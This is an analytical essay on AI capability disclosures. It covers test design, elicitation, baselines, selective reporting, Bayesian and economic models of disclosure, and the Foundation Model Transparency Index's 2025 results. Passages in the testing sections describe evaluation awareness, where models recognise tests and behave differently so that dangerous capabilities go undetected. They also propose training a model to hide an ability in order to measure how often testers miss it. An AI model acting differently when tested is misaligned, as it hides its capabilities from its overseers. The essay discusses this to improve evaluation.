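# Agreed transparency benchmarks: what a meaningful disclosure of AI capabilities would contain

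## What a capability disclosure is and how it can be empty

A capability disclosure is a statement by an AI developer or a state about what its AI systems can do. It may go to the public, a regulator, an independent evaluator or another state. Most disclosures today come from the companies that build large general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. With each major model, the company usually publishes a document with test scores in biology, hacking, software engineering and many other areas, along with its own interpretation of them. The document sometimes runs to 200 pages or more, but a reader can finish it without learning what the model can do.

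*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes its definition of "capability" from philosophy: a system has the capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". Nobody can observe that directly. A test shows performance, which is what the model did on one occasion under one set of conditions. Success is stronger evidence of a capability than failure is of its absence, because a model that solves a problem without cheating can solve it, while a model that fails may lack the ability or may have run out of time, refused to answer or hit a bug in the test.

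### How developers test a model

A capability evaluation is any procedure for finding out what a model can do. The easiest kind to run is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes one with 322 questions on virology. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false one.

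Answering such questions is different from doing laboratory work. According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties in early 2025, but it remained unclear whether a beginner could use such a model to do any practical laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt a set of tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of the time. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

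So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, though the result looks like no help at all. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with models of about the same age as those in the first trial. The AI users were 4.16 times as accurate as the people with only the internet, and the models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. A developer could truthfully cite any one of these results, and readers would form very different ideas of the same generation of models depending on which one they saw.

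Developers also ask specialists to probe a model, a practice known as red teaming. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes experts who worked out catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. Two of the chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. If Anthropic had published only an average, outsiders would not know that the experts disagreed so sharply.

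*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), by the industry's Frontier Model Forum, sorts assessments by purpose. Relative assessments compare models on benchmarks, bottleneck assessments test the abilities that experts think matter most to a threat, and threat simulations imitate a realistic scenario.

### Why a score means little by itself

Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, training and computing effort to bring out a model's best performance, and it can change the model's score substantially. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute varied how many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) each model could use before the test ended. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points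 on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software test whose usual token limit is already large, nearly doubling the limit added 0.3 points.

The exact figures deserve little weight, since the models varied widely and the mathematics sample had only 12 problems. The trend across generations matters more. Newer models reached higher scores at large computing budgets, so a developer that keeps last year's budget may understate each new model's capabilities by more than the last one's. McFadyen and colleagues want testers to report a curve of performance against computing budget instead of a single number.

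Refusals also make scores harder to interpret, because companies train their models to turn down dangerous requests. On a 60-question test of hard-to-find biological know-how, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 63%, or 90% if every refusal was counted as correct. The expert comparison score was 80%, so the model falls well below or well above the experts depending on how refusals are scored. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both scores, but neither measures the model's true ability, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly.

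Some evaluation errors are accidental. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) collects cases where scores were too high or too low. Web-browsing agents came across a benchmark's answers online and copied them. A scoring bug in another test made Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 look 16% worse than it was. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and concluded that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

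Even a sound score needs a baseline, a comparison score that usually comes from human experts. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the virology test described above and the same expert results, but they set different baselines. OpenAI uses 31%, roughly what the 80th-percentile expert scored, while Anthropic uses the experts' average, 22.1%. Both companies' current models score above 55%, which exceeds both baselines, but a model that scored 27% would have exceeded only Anthropic's. A baseline also depends on which people took the test, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, asks developers to state how many people took it, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them.

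### From test results to a model report

Developers publish a model report, also called a model card or system card, with a model. The report depends on the developer's safety framework, which sets out which capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a framework. Nine of them had capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger protections, and seven had said they intended to bring out a model's full capabilities in testing. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework.

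Deciding whether a model's scores put it over a threshold always takes judgement. Astra beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, counting refusals as successes, and OpenAI decided as a precaution to treat it as having crossed the lower of its two thresholds. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make a chemical or biological weapon, which no single score can establish. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the model report for Mythos 5.2, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the biology scores had gone up without crossing the next threshold, and that Anthropic should make clear how high they would have had to go. The complaint seems fair, because outsiders can't tell how much the tests affected the decision unless the company states what result would have changed it.

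### Who reads a disclosure, and for what

The public, including the journalists and researchers who inform it, wants to know what is coming and whether to believe the company. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reported that experts wanted benchmark results, forecasts and red-teaming findings concrete enough for outsiders to judge a safety claim. The experts also wanted this information early, because biosecurity specialists can't prepare for an ability they don't know about.

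To decide whether a developer has met its duties, a regulator may need to ask about models that no customer has used. Charnock (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, proposes categories of information about models used inside the companies that built them. Developers could use these categories in both public model reports and the private reports that regulators are starting to require.

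Independent evaluators need the most detail because they try to repeat a test or find what is wrong with it. They need the prompts, the tools, the computing budget, the transcripts and the exact version of the model. A rival state wants to know only whether the other side has, or will soon have, an ability that threatens it, and it has strong reason to suspect a false answer.

These needs conflict, most of all over elicitation. An evaluator can't interpret a score without knowing how the developer obtained it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as a mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous ones could be sensitive to share. Instructions for measuring the worst a model can do also partly explain how to make it do it. One public document is unlikely to satisfy all four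 readers, and one that tells a customer enough may be useless to an evaluator.

### Five ways to publish and tell little

Take an invented company, Calder, which publishes a model report on an invented model, Larch.

The report may omit what matters, as when Calder gives Larch's scores in mathematics and translation but leaves out the test in which Larch helped beginners break into a bank's network. Sometimes the whole report is missing when the model is released. In 2025, as Transformer noted, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no model report. Omission is the hardest fault for outsiders to detect, because they have to know already what the report should have contained.

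A capability disclosure may lack the detail a reader needs to judge it. For example, Calder writes that Larch "performed below expert level" in virology but doesn't give the score, the number of experts or the time they had. Such omissions are common. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined three reports and found that some recommended details were missing from all three.

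A precise score may still be impossible to compare with any other. Calder reports 71% on its own edited version of a public coding test, with three attempts per task where other companies allow one. Real reports come close to this by accident. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5* compiles scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on two versions of the Terminal-Bench coding test, 82.7 on version 2.0 and 78.2 on version 2.1. Anthropic's Mythos Preview has only a version 2.0 score, 82.0. Comparing 82.0 with 78.2 would put Anthropic's model clearly ahead, but the two are about level on version 2.0.

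A disclosure can also give results for a version or date that no longer applies. Calder tests Larch in March, trains it for two more months, and prints the March scores in the report for the June release. Some mismatch is hard to avoid, since testing takes time and training continues. Anthropic ran its red teaming on an earlier copy of Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards removed, partly because the finished model would have refused too many of the questions, and it told readers so. Results also change after publication. OpenAI found a faulty configuration in a medical test, corrected Astra's scores 19 days after release, and recorded the correction in a dated change log. Readers can still use an old result if the report gives its date and the model version, because they can then tell that it is old.

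Last, outsiders may be unable to check the disclosure. Calder states that a confidential test found no dangerous ability in Larch, but lets no outsider see the questions, the transcripts or the model. Companies run most of their own tests, and Transformer quoted the policy researcher Peter Wildeford as saying that they "both do the homework and grade the homework". There are good reasons for secrecy, since public questions can end up in the next model's training data and some questions are hazardous in themselves, but these reasons don't make the claim any easier to believe.

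Fixing one of these faults does little to fix the others. Calder could supply every missing detail about Larch, in the same format all its competitors use, and the numbers could still be false.

### Disclosing, verifying, limiting

A capability disclosure is a statement about what an AI system can do, such as an announcement by Calder that its model Larch can find unknown security flaws. Verifying the disclosure means checking it against evidence that Calder does not control. An evaluator with access to Larch could verify it by running its own tests and getting the same result. A limit is a binding rule against building, using or releasing something, such as a law that forbids the sale of models with this ability.

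A company can disclose a capability and still release the model. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest cybersecurity threshold in its framework, and released the model with stronger safeguards in the same announcement. Nothing in the framework required the disclosure to stop the release. A duty to disclose also does not ensure that what a company discloses is true. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which deals with rules on training data, describes a gap between what companies must disclose and any mechanism for ensuring its accuracy, and finds similar problems in the enforcement of American food labels.

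It is also easier to verify that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. An evaluator can confirm an ability by watching the model succeed. To confirm that the ability is absent, the evaluator would have to rule out that any better prompt or larger budget would let the model succeed, and *The Singapore Consensus* acknowledges that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability.

### What agreement adds

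A transparency benchmark is an agreed list of what a disclosure must contain, with a method for scoring disclosures against it. Researchers already write their own lists and grade companies against them, as in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Agreement among the parties themselves would add common definitions, which are now missing even where the wording is similar. In the frameworks that METR excerpts, OpenAI defines its lower biological threshold by "meaningful" help to novices compared with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind defines its own by additional expected harm compared with a world without generative AI. Two companies could therefore test the same model, report honestly and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

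Agreement would also settle the definitions before anyone knows the results. A developer that chooses its baseline, token budget or treatment of refusals after seeing the scores can also choose the finding, as Astra's 63% and 90% show. Medical researchers guard against this by registering their main outcome in advance, and Hong and colleagues did the same for their laboratory trial. The drawback of agreeing on tests in advance is that they become less informative as models improve. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four lower-threshold biology tests because models may have become too capable for them. A fixed list would soon measure nothing of interest, so the parties would also have to agree on how to change it.

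This is urgent because governments and companies are making promises faster than they are defining terms. On September 29, 2026, six companies agreed to outside audits in the voluntary White House Accord (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but the accord specifies no single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The White House had finalised a separate framework for testing advanced models in August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, the group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that developers disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Britain is seeking a "Manchester Compact" among states that would cover the disclosure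 of risks, and on December 4 LaCasse reported that several leading developers had signed ten principles for responsible development (*UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). The companies in the White House Accord have promised to meet regularly to establish standards, so the contents of a common disclosure are still open to negotiation.

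## What makes a disclosure informative in theory

A disclosure is informative to the extent that it would have been different if the facts had been different. Suppose Calder announces that Larch stayed below the danger threshold in testing. If Calder would have announced the same thing had Larch been dangerous, readers learn nothing from the announcement about whether Larch is dangerous, even if the announcement is true.

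The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the report appearing if the model is dangerous, divided by the probability of the same report appearing if the model is safe. A ratio of 1 means that the reader has learned nothing. A ratio well below 1 is reassuring, and a ratio well above 1 is alarming. Bayes' rule then turns the reader's old belief into a new one:

> odds of danger after the report = odds of danger before the report × likelihood ratio

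Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 30% chance of danger means odds of 3 to 7.

The rule applies to the report rather than the test, because readers see only the report. Both probabilities therefore have to account for everything that shapes the report, including how hard the testers tried and which results the company chose to publish.

### A worked example

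A reader initially sees a 30% chance that Larch is dangerous. Calder then reports that Larch stayed below the threshold. If the test was rigorous, a dangerous model would get this result only 10% of the time, and a safe one 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1/9, so the odds of danger fall from 3/7 to 1/21, a chance of about 4.5%.

With weak elicitation, the testers give the model poor tools and little computing time. A dangerous model then stays below the threshold 80% of the time and a safe one 95% of the time. The ratio of those rates is 0.84, so a result below the threshold lowers the chance of danger only to about 26.5%. Calder could publish the same sentence after either test. A reader who can't tell which test Calder ran, and thinks the two equally likely, ends up at about 17%. Even if Calder ran the rigorous test, leaving out the method removes about half of the reassurance.

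The weak test is more informative when a model crosses the threshold than when it doesn't. It flags 20% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, so a reader who learned that Larch had crossed the threshold would raise their estimate of the probability that it is dangerous from 30% to 63%.

Selective reporting can do as much damage as weak testing, even when every test is sound. Suppose Calder runs five rigorous tests with independent errors and publishes one reassuring result. A safe model will almost certainly produce at least one. A dangerous model will be flagged by all five tests 59% of the time (0.9^5), leaving Calder a reassuring result to publish the other 41% of the time. The published result therefore lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 15%. If Calder had run twenty tests, the chance would fall only to about 27%.

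| What Calder did | Chance of this report if Larch is dangerous | Chance of this report if Larch is safe | Chance of danger after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran one rigorous test | 10% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Ran one weak test | 80% | 95% | 26.5% |
| Ran one or the other without saying which | 45% | 92.5% | 17% |
| Ran five rigorous tests and published one reassuring result | 41% | nearly 100% | 15% |

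The four unpublished results could matter far more than the published one. The full record would put the chance of danger at 99.7% if all four were alarms and below 1 in 100,000 if all four were reassuring, yet the sentence Calder published is true in both cases.

Real tests of one model are unlikely to be independent, because they share testers, tools and blind spots. If the five tests always agreed, picking one would do no harm, but running the other four would add nothing. The harm from selection therefore lies somewhere between the cases of full independence and complete agreement, so the figure of 1 in 100,000 is not credible.

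Suppose a regulator allows a release only when the chance of danger is below 10%. If it knew what Calder had done, it would approve Larch after the single rigorous test and refuse in the other three cases. If it mistook the selected result for the only one, it would approve Larch in that case too.

### Ranking one test above another

In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell, following Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, defined one experiment as more informative than another if it serves a decision-maker at least as well in every possible decision. He proved that this holds exactly when one could produce the less informative experiment by garbling the other, which means scrambling its results at random without looking at the facts again.

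Calder's weak test is a garbling of its rigorous one. Suppose a developer ran the rigorous test but passed on only 31 in 32 reassuring results as reassuring, and also reported 25 in 32 alarms as reassuring. Its reports would have exactly the error rates of the weak test, so weak elicitation is equivalent to running the rigorous test and then hiding most of its alarms.

That is hard to guess from the error rates, because the weak test raises a false alarm on only 5% of safe models, compared with 10% for the rigorous test, and Calder could truthfully advertise this. By Blackwell's theorem, no reader should prefer the weak test for that reason, whatever they plan to do with the result. Blackwell (1953) showed in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that when there are only two possibilities, such as dangerous and safe, each test's two error rates are enough to compare the tests.

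A more informative experiment spreads the reader's possible beliefs further apart, as QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains. The rigorous test will move the reader to either 4.5% or 79%, and the weak one to either 26.5% or 63%. Weighted by how likely each result is, both pairs average 30%, the reader's starting belief, because a reader can't expect in advance to end up more worried or less.

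Many pairs of tests can't be ranked. For example, a test might flag a model only when testers have watched it carry out an attack from start to finish. This test never flags a safe model, but it misses half of the dangerous ones. A flag therefore proves that a model is dangerous, which the rigorous test can't do, but an unflagged model still has about an 18% chance of being dangerous. A prosecutor who needs proof would choose this test, while a regulator deciding on a release would choose the rigorous one. Many pairs of disclosures can't be ranked either, so giving each model report a single overall score favours some readers' decisions over others'.

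### What silence should mean

Developers often publish nothing about a test. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in 1981 that people should assume the worst when a company withholds information, and that this prospect would make companies disclose without any law. Grossman wrote about warranties and product quality. In a sales model in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers expect that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product.

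In a simple example, ten developers each have a model with a different danger score, from 1 to 10, and each can prove its score. If readers assume that a silent developer has an average score, 5.5, every developer with a score of 5 or less will publish to look better than that. The developers still silent now average 8, so those with scores of 6 and 7 publish too. This continues until only the developer with a score of 10 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked reliably, a transparency law would add little, because readers would take a refusal to publish as an admission of a high danger score.

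The argument needs strong assumptions. Publishing must have no downside, whereas a real developer may give away trade secrets or hazardous details. Everyone must also agree on which results are good news. A high score in hacking may attract customers and worry a regulator, so a developer that withholds its score could have either a weak product or a dangerous one.

Readers must also know that the developer has a result to hide. Suppose Calder would publish the result of its rigorous test only if it was reassuring, and it publishes nothing. A reader who knows that Calder ran the test should put the chance of danger at 79%. If there was only an even chance that Calder ran it, the figure is about 43%, because Calder may have no result to publish. This gives developers a reason to be vague about their testing programmes, or to avoid running tests whose results they might have to explain. A duty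 to state which tests took place removes the uncertainty about whether a test was run, even if the scores stay confidential.

Economists can study the last assumption, that readers are sceptical enough, in a laboratory. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to another player, the receiver, who then guessed it. Senders couldn't lie about the number. They earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. With full unravelling, every sender with a number above 1 would reveal it, and receivers would treat silence as a 1.

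Instead, senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers guessed too generously when a number was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. Senders who withheld more tended to expect more generous guesses, and senders' expectations were accurate on average, so they understood the game and correctly judged that withholding would help them.

A number from 1 to 5 is much simpler than a model report, and a regulator's specialist may be more suspicious than a laboratory subject. The feedback result is still relevant to AI, because readers of model reports seldom find out what a developer left out and so have little chance to learn. A VoxEU column on the experiment concluded that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". A transparency benchmark could do this by requiring an entry for every item, even if that entry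 is "not tested" or "tested, result withheld".

### When nobody can check

The unravelling argument assumes that a developer can keep quiet but can't lie. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed cheap talk, in which a better-informed party can say anything without penalty and the listener has no way to check it. A company that describes a confidential test is closer to this second situation.

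In their standard example, applied to AI, a model's danger lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the developer always wants readers to believe a figure 0.1 lower than the truth. Exact reporting can't last, because if readers took the figures at face value, the developer would subtract 0.1, readers would learn to add it back, and the developer would subtract more.

A vocabulary of two words can last, with "low" covering danger levels from 0 to 0.7 and "high" covering the rest. A reader who hears "low" assumes 0.35, the middle of that range, and one who hears "high" assumes 0.85. When the true danger is 0.7, the developer would like the reader to believe 0.6. That is halfway between 0.35 and 0.85, so the developer has no reason to prefer either word. It prefers "low" when the danger is below 0.7 and "high" when it is above, which is why the reader can believe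 it. If the developer wanted to understate the danger by 0.25 or more, even two words would not work, and readers should ignore the disclosure.

In this theoretical model, a broad rating such as "low risk" may be all that an unchecked developer can credibly communicate, even if it publishes more precise figures. The theory leaves out reputation, legal penalties and the possibility that the truth comes out later, all of which give real companies some reason to be honest. It does show why verification matters. Evidence that readers can check, or a serious penalty for lying, makes a developer less likely to issue a reassuring report when its AI model is dangerous, which lowers the likelihood ratio.

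### Disclosure as communication

The economic models mostly assume that a reader receives the message and understands it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill starts from the possibility that they don't. In *Accountability, trust and informed consent in medical practice and research* (2004), she asks whether duties to be transparent are anything more than duties to disclose, which overlook the need for genuine communication. She wrote in *The Independent* that anyone who aims to communicate must try to be intelligible to their audience and try to let that audience assess what they have been told.

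O'Neill later sat on the working group for *Science as an open enterprise* (2012), a report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, on research data. It found that "mere disclosure of data has very little value" and called instead for "intelligent openness", which has four requirements. Data must be accessible, so that people can readily find them, and intelligible to those who want to scrutinise them. They must be assessable, so that recipients can tell how reliable the claims are, who made them and who paid. They must also be usable by others, which requires background information about how the researchers obtained them.

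Three of the four fit the formal definition closely. Readers who can't find a report stay at 30%, however good the test behind it. An unintelligible report is garbled in Blackwell's sense, because the reader's confusion scrambles the result. Assessability is the most important, because a reader who can't judge the test can't work out the likelihood ratio, as when Calder's unexplained result left the chance of danger at 17%. Usability goes beyond the definition, since other researchers can use the data to answer questions that the developer never asked. In 2011, after scientists released a draft genome of the bacterium behind a deadly outbreak in Hamburg, researchers elsewhere assembled it within 24 hours and filed two dozen reports within a week.

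None of the four requirements calls for completeness. Calder could meet them all by publishing its one favourable test in plain language, with full methods and raw data, while withholding four alarming results. The Royal Society recognised this problem in a separate recommendation on data from industry, which asked companies and regulators to include negative or null results when they agree on what to share. For capability disclosures, completeness should be a core requirement, since it can matter more than the other four together.

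The Royal Society also held that intelligibility depends on the audience. Britain's medicines regulator clearly defines the data that a clinical trial application must include, but it is much harder to decide what a patients' group should get from the same research.

O'Neill argues more sharply that publicity can make people less candid. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, which Nguyen quotes in *Transparency is Surveillance*, she warned that people who expect everything they write to become public "may massage the truth", and that employers may write bland and uninformative references. Nguyen, also a philosopher, adds that demands for public transparency push experts to justify themselves in terms non-experts accept, and so to hide their actual reasons.

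In formal terms, publication is part of the experiment because it can change what evaluators write. If Calder's red team knows that journalists will read its notes, it may write the same cautious paragraph about a dangerous model as about a safe one, which would move the likelihood ratio towards 1. A regulator could then learn more from a confidential report than anyone could learn from a public one. How often this happens is an empirical question. O'Neill observed in *Transparency and the Ethics of Communication* (2006) that many British institutions seemed less trusted after fifteen years of transparency requirements, but she also asked whether the evidence of declining trust was misleading.

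In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford list ten limitations of transparency as a way to hold algorithms to account. Blackwell's mathematics leaves some of these out. An extra page can never hurt his ideal decision-maker, who can ignore it without effort. Real readers have limited time, and an organisation can hide an important fact in so much detail that nobody finds it. Systems also change, so even complete access shows only how a system is at one moment.

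Ananny and Crawford's central claim is that looking inside an algorithm isn't enough, because its effects depend on the people and institutions around it. The formal definition can account for part of this if "dangerous" means dangerous in the hands of particular users with particular tools and safeguards, but somebody has to write that definition before any probability makes sense. Ananny and Crawford are also right that exposure achieves little when nobody has the power to act on it. A report has no value to a regulator who would make the same decision whatever it contained, however much it changes the regulator's beliefs.

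### When disclosure changes behaviour

Disclosure laws usually exist to make organisations act differently. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, describe this process as a cycle. A law makes an organisation publish something new, users notice it and change their choices, and the organisation notices those changes and adjusts its practices. The cycle can fail at any step. They found that it generally works only when the information becomes part of the everyday decisions of both users and organisations.

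Los Angeles County's restaurant grades are their example of success. Since 1997, restaurants there have had to display a grade of A, B or C in the window, based on an inspector's 100-point checklist. Customers see the grade when they are deciding where to eat. Early research found that revenue rose for restaurants with high grades and fell for those with a C. It also found that hygiene improved and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses.

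State rules on disclosing medical errors did much worse, although the stakes were higher. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that such errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and some hospitals were ten times safer than others. But telling an error from an unavoidable complication can take a long investigation, few people are present when an error happens, and most patients choose a hospital on the advice of doctors, family and friends. Dangerous AI capabilities look more like medical errors than like dirty kitchens, because they are hard to measure and the company holds the evidence.

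Fung and colleagues also distinguish between whether a disclosure rule changes behavior and whether it achieves its aim. American rules on reporting toxic pollution led manufacturers to cut their overall releases of the listed chemicals, though some may have switched to unlisted ones that were more toxic. A fixed list of AI tests could lead to the same kind of substitution. However, manufacturers promised drastic cuts nearly a year before the first pollution figures came out. The likelihood ratio does not capture this benefit because it treats the facts as fixed, while a company that expects to disclose may change them first.

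*Transparency Policies*, a later policy brief by Fung, Graham and colleagues (2007), lists six conditions under which disclosure works best. One is that it must be acceptable for some people to end up better protected than others. The US Congress banned leaded petrol instead of labelling it and letting drivers choose, because labels would have left children exposed to lead from the cars of drivers who still bought it. Disclosure has the same problem with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, since the victims wouldn't be the customers who read the model report. For such risks, disclosure can inform a regulator's decision but can't replace it. The brief also calls for penalties and audits, and notes that nobody knew how accurate the toxic pollution figures were because there was no systematic way to audit them.

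### What a common standard would need

The most valuable number in the worked example is how often the test would miss a dangerous model, which a test score doesn't show. A developer could estimate this by training a model to hide a known ability and measuring how often its testers fail to find it. Without such an estimate, the developer should at least describe its elicitation in enough detail for an expert to make one. It also needs to state how many tests it ran, including those it abandoned, and how it chose which results to publish, preferably under a rule fixed beforehand. If it withholds a result, it should say so, because readers can't interpret silence otherwise. Somebody outside the company must be able to check at least some of this, with a penalty for false statements. The developer or regulator should also state in advance which result would change its decision.

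Even a perfect report would not settle every disagreement. Two people can accept the same rigorous test of Larch and still disagree because they started with different estimates. The same result would lower an estimate of 5% to 0.6% and an estimate of 70% to 21%. How much risk is too much depends on how bad the harm would be and who would bear it, which Bayes' rule does not determine.

A test's error rates may be unknowable for a new kind of ability, since there are no earlier dangerous models to try it on. Evaluation awareness also makes these rates unstable, because the chance of missing a danger then depends on the model as well as the testers.

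Blackwell's theorem concerns a single decision-maker, for whom more information is never harmful. A public report has many readers, and some may want to use the dangerous capability it describes.

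## Scoring what developers publish and what they change

Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton have scored developers of large general-purpose models in the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third and latest edition.

### How the Transparency Index works

The Index scores each company on 100 indicators about its main model, each worth one point or zero. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into the model, such as training data, computing power and money. The 30 "model" indicators cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards. The 36 "downstream" indicators cover the model's use, including how many people use it, what the company forbids and how it handles incidents. Companies receive a definition of each indicator, notes on what earns the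 point and a sample answer.

For the 2025 edition, the team asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven agreed. Ten did not take part, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. One company said it didn't see itself as an AI developer. The team judged the remaining six (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) too important to leave out, so it wrote their reports from public documents. An AI agent also searched the same kinds of documents. On average, it found more information than the researchers on 13 indicators per company and less on eight, but it also returned irrelevant material that took an expert to recognise.

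Two researchers then scored each answer separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company received its draft scores and had a week to give a first response, which often led to long email exchanges and meetings. On average, companies corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.7 points at this stage. That is almost a quarter of the final average score, so a company that ignored its draft could miss out on many points.

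### What companies leave out

The average score in 2025 was 41 out of 100, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page. It was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little to gain from a high one.

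Companies were most secretive about how they build their models and who uses them. On average they earned 15% of the points for the properties of their training data, 25% for usage and 26% for computing power. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much computing power their final training run took.

Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations, but only IBM and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that saw the answers during training can do well from memory, so overlap makes a high score less convincing but has little effect on how far a low score can be trusted. In a test for a dangerous ability, undisclosed overlap is therefore more likely to cause a false alarm than to hide a danger.

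Companies revealed less about risks than about capabilities. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results with the model, and only IBM gave outsiders enough information to repeat its risk tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because good capability results attract customers, while risk results may attract lawsuits. *Who Evaluates AI’s Social Impacts?* (2025) similarly found in interviews that developers often gave low priority to disclosing facts that only they could supply, such as where their data came from and what training cost, unless disclosure helped sell the product or the law required it. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build on it and so have more reason to ask questions.

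### How much transparency really fell

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* announced the 2025 results of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and its *AI Index Report 2026* also reported a decline after a year of improvement. The average score fell by 17 points, mostly because the Transparency Index scored a different set of companies. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22 points, and five companies from 2024 dropped out. The nine companies scored in both years lost only about six points on average.

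Even those six points reflect changes in both the companies and the rules. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The team wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36, often making them stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point with a vague description of several things its model could do, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

Scores also depend on how the team gathered information. In 2023 it relied on what companies had already made public. In 2024 companies wrote their own reports, which disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, and this accounts for much of that year's 21-point rise. The 2025 edition combined the two methods, and reports written by the team scored about half as much as those written by companies. Outsiders can't find some information, such as an internal organisation chart, unless the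 company publishes it.

This gap reflects both effort and secrecy. On six indicators that anyone can check, such as whether the company has released its model's weights, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. The companies that did not write their own reports were therefore somewhat less open on these indicators too, but the gap was proportionally smaller than in the total scores. The two causes are hard to separate at Mistral, which lost 37 points in the year it stopped writing its own report. In the same year, its main model changed from one that anyone could download to a closed one. The other eight companies lost only about two points on average, but that average combines large gains at IBM and Writer with losses at the other six.

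The 17-point fall is a poor measure of how many companies became more secretive, but some did. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

### What a checklist measures

Checklists are popular because scorers who follow the same notes usually agree, and because a company can see exactly what would earn it another point, which sometimes leads it to publish something new. Sixteen companies had promised the US government that they would protect their models from theft. An earlier study found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 Index, eight of 13 companies had published this information, partly because the scoring prompted them to.

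A list of indicators also shows what developers don't disclose. For 27 indicators, Anthropic said the information is proprietary. Google acknowledged that it doesn't disclose the information for 30 indicators, and Amazon acknowledged the same for 33. Google gave reasons for some of its omissions, such as the risk of revealing trade secrets.

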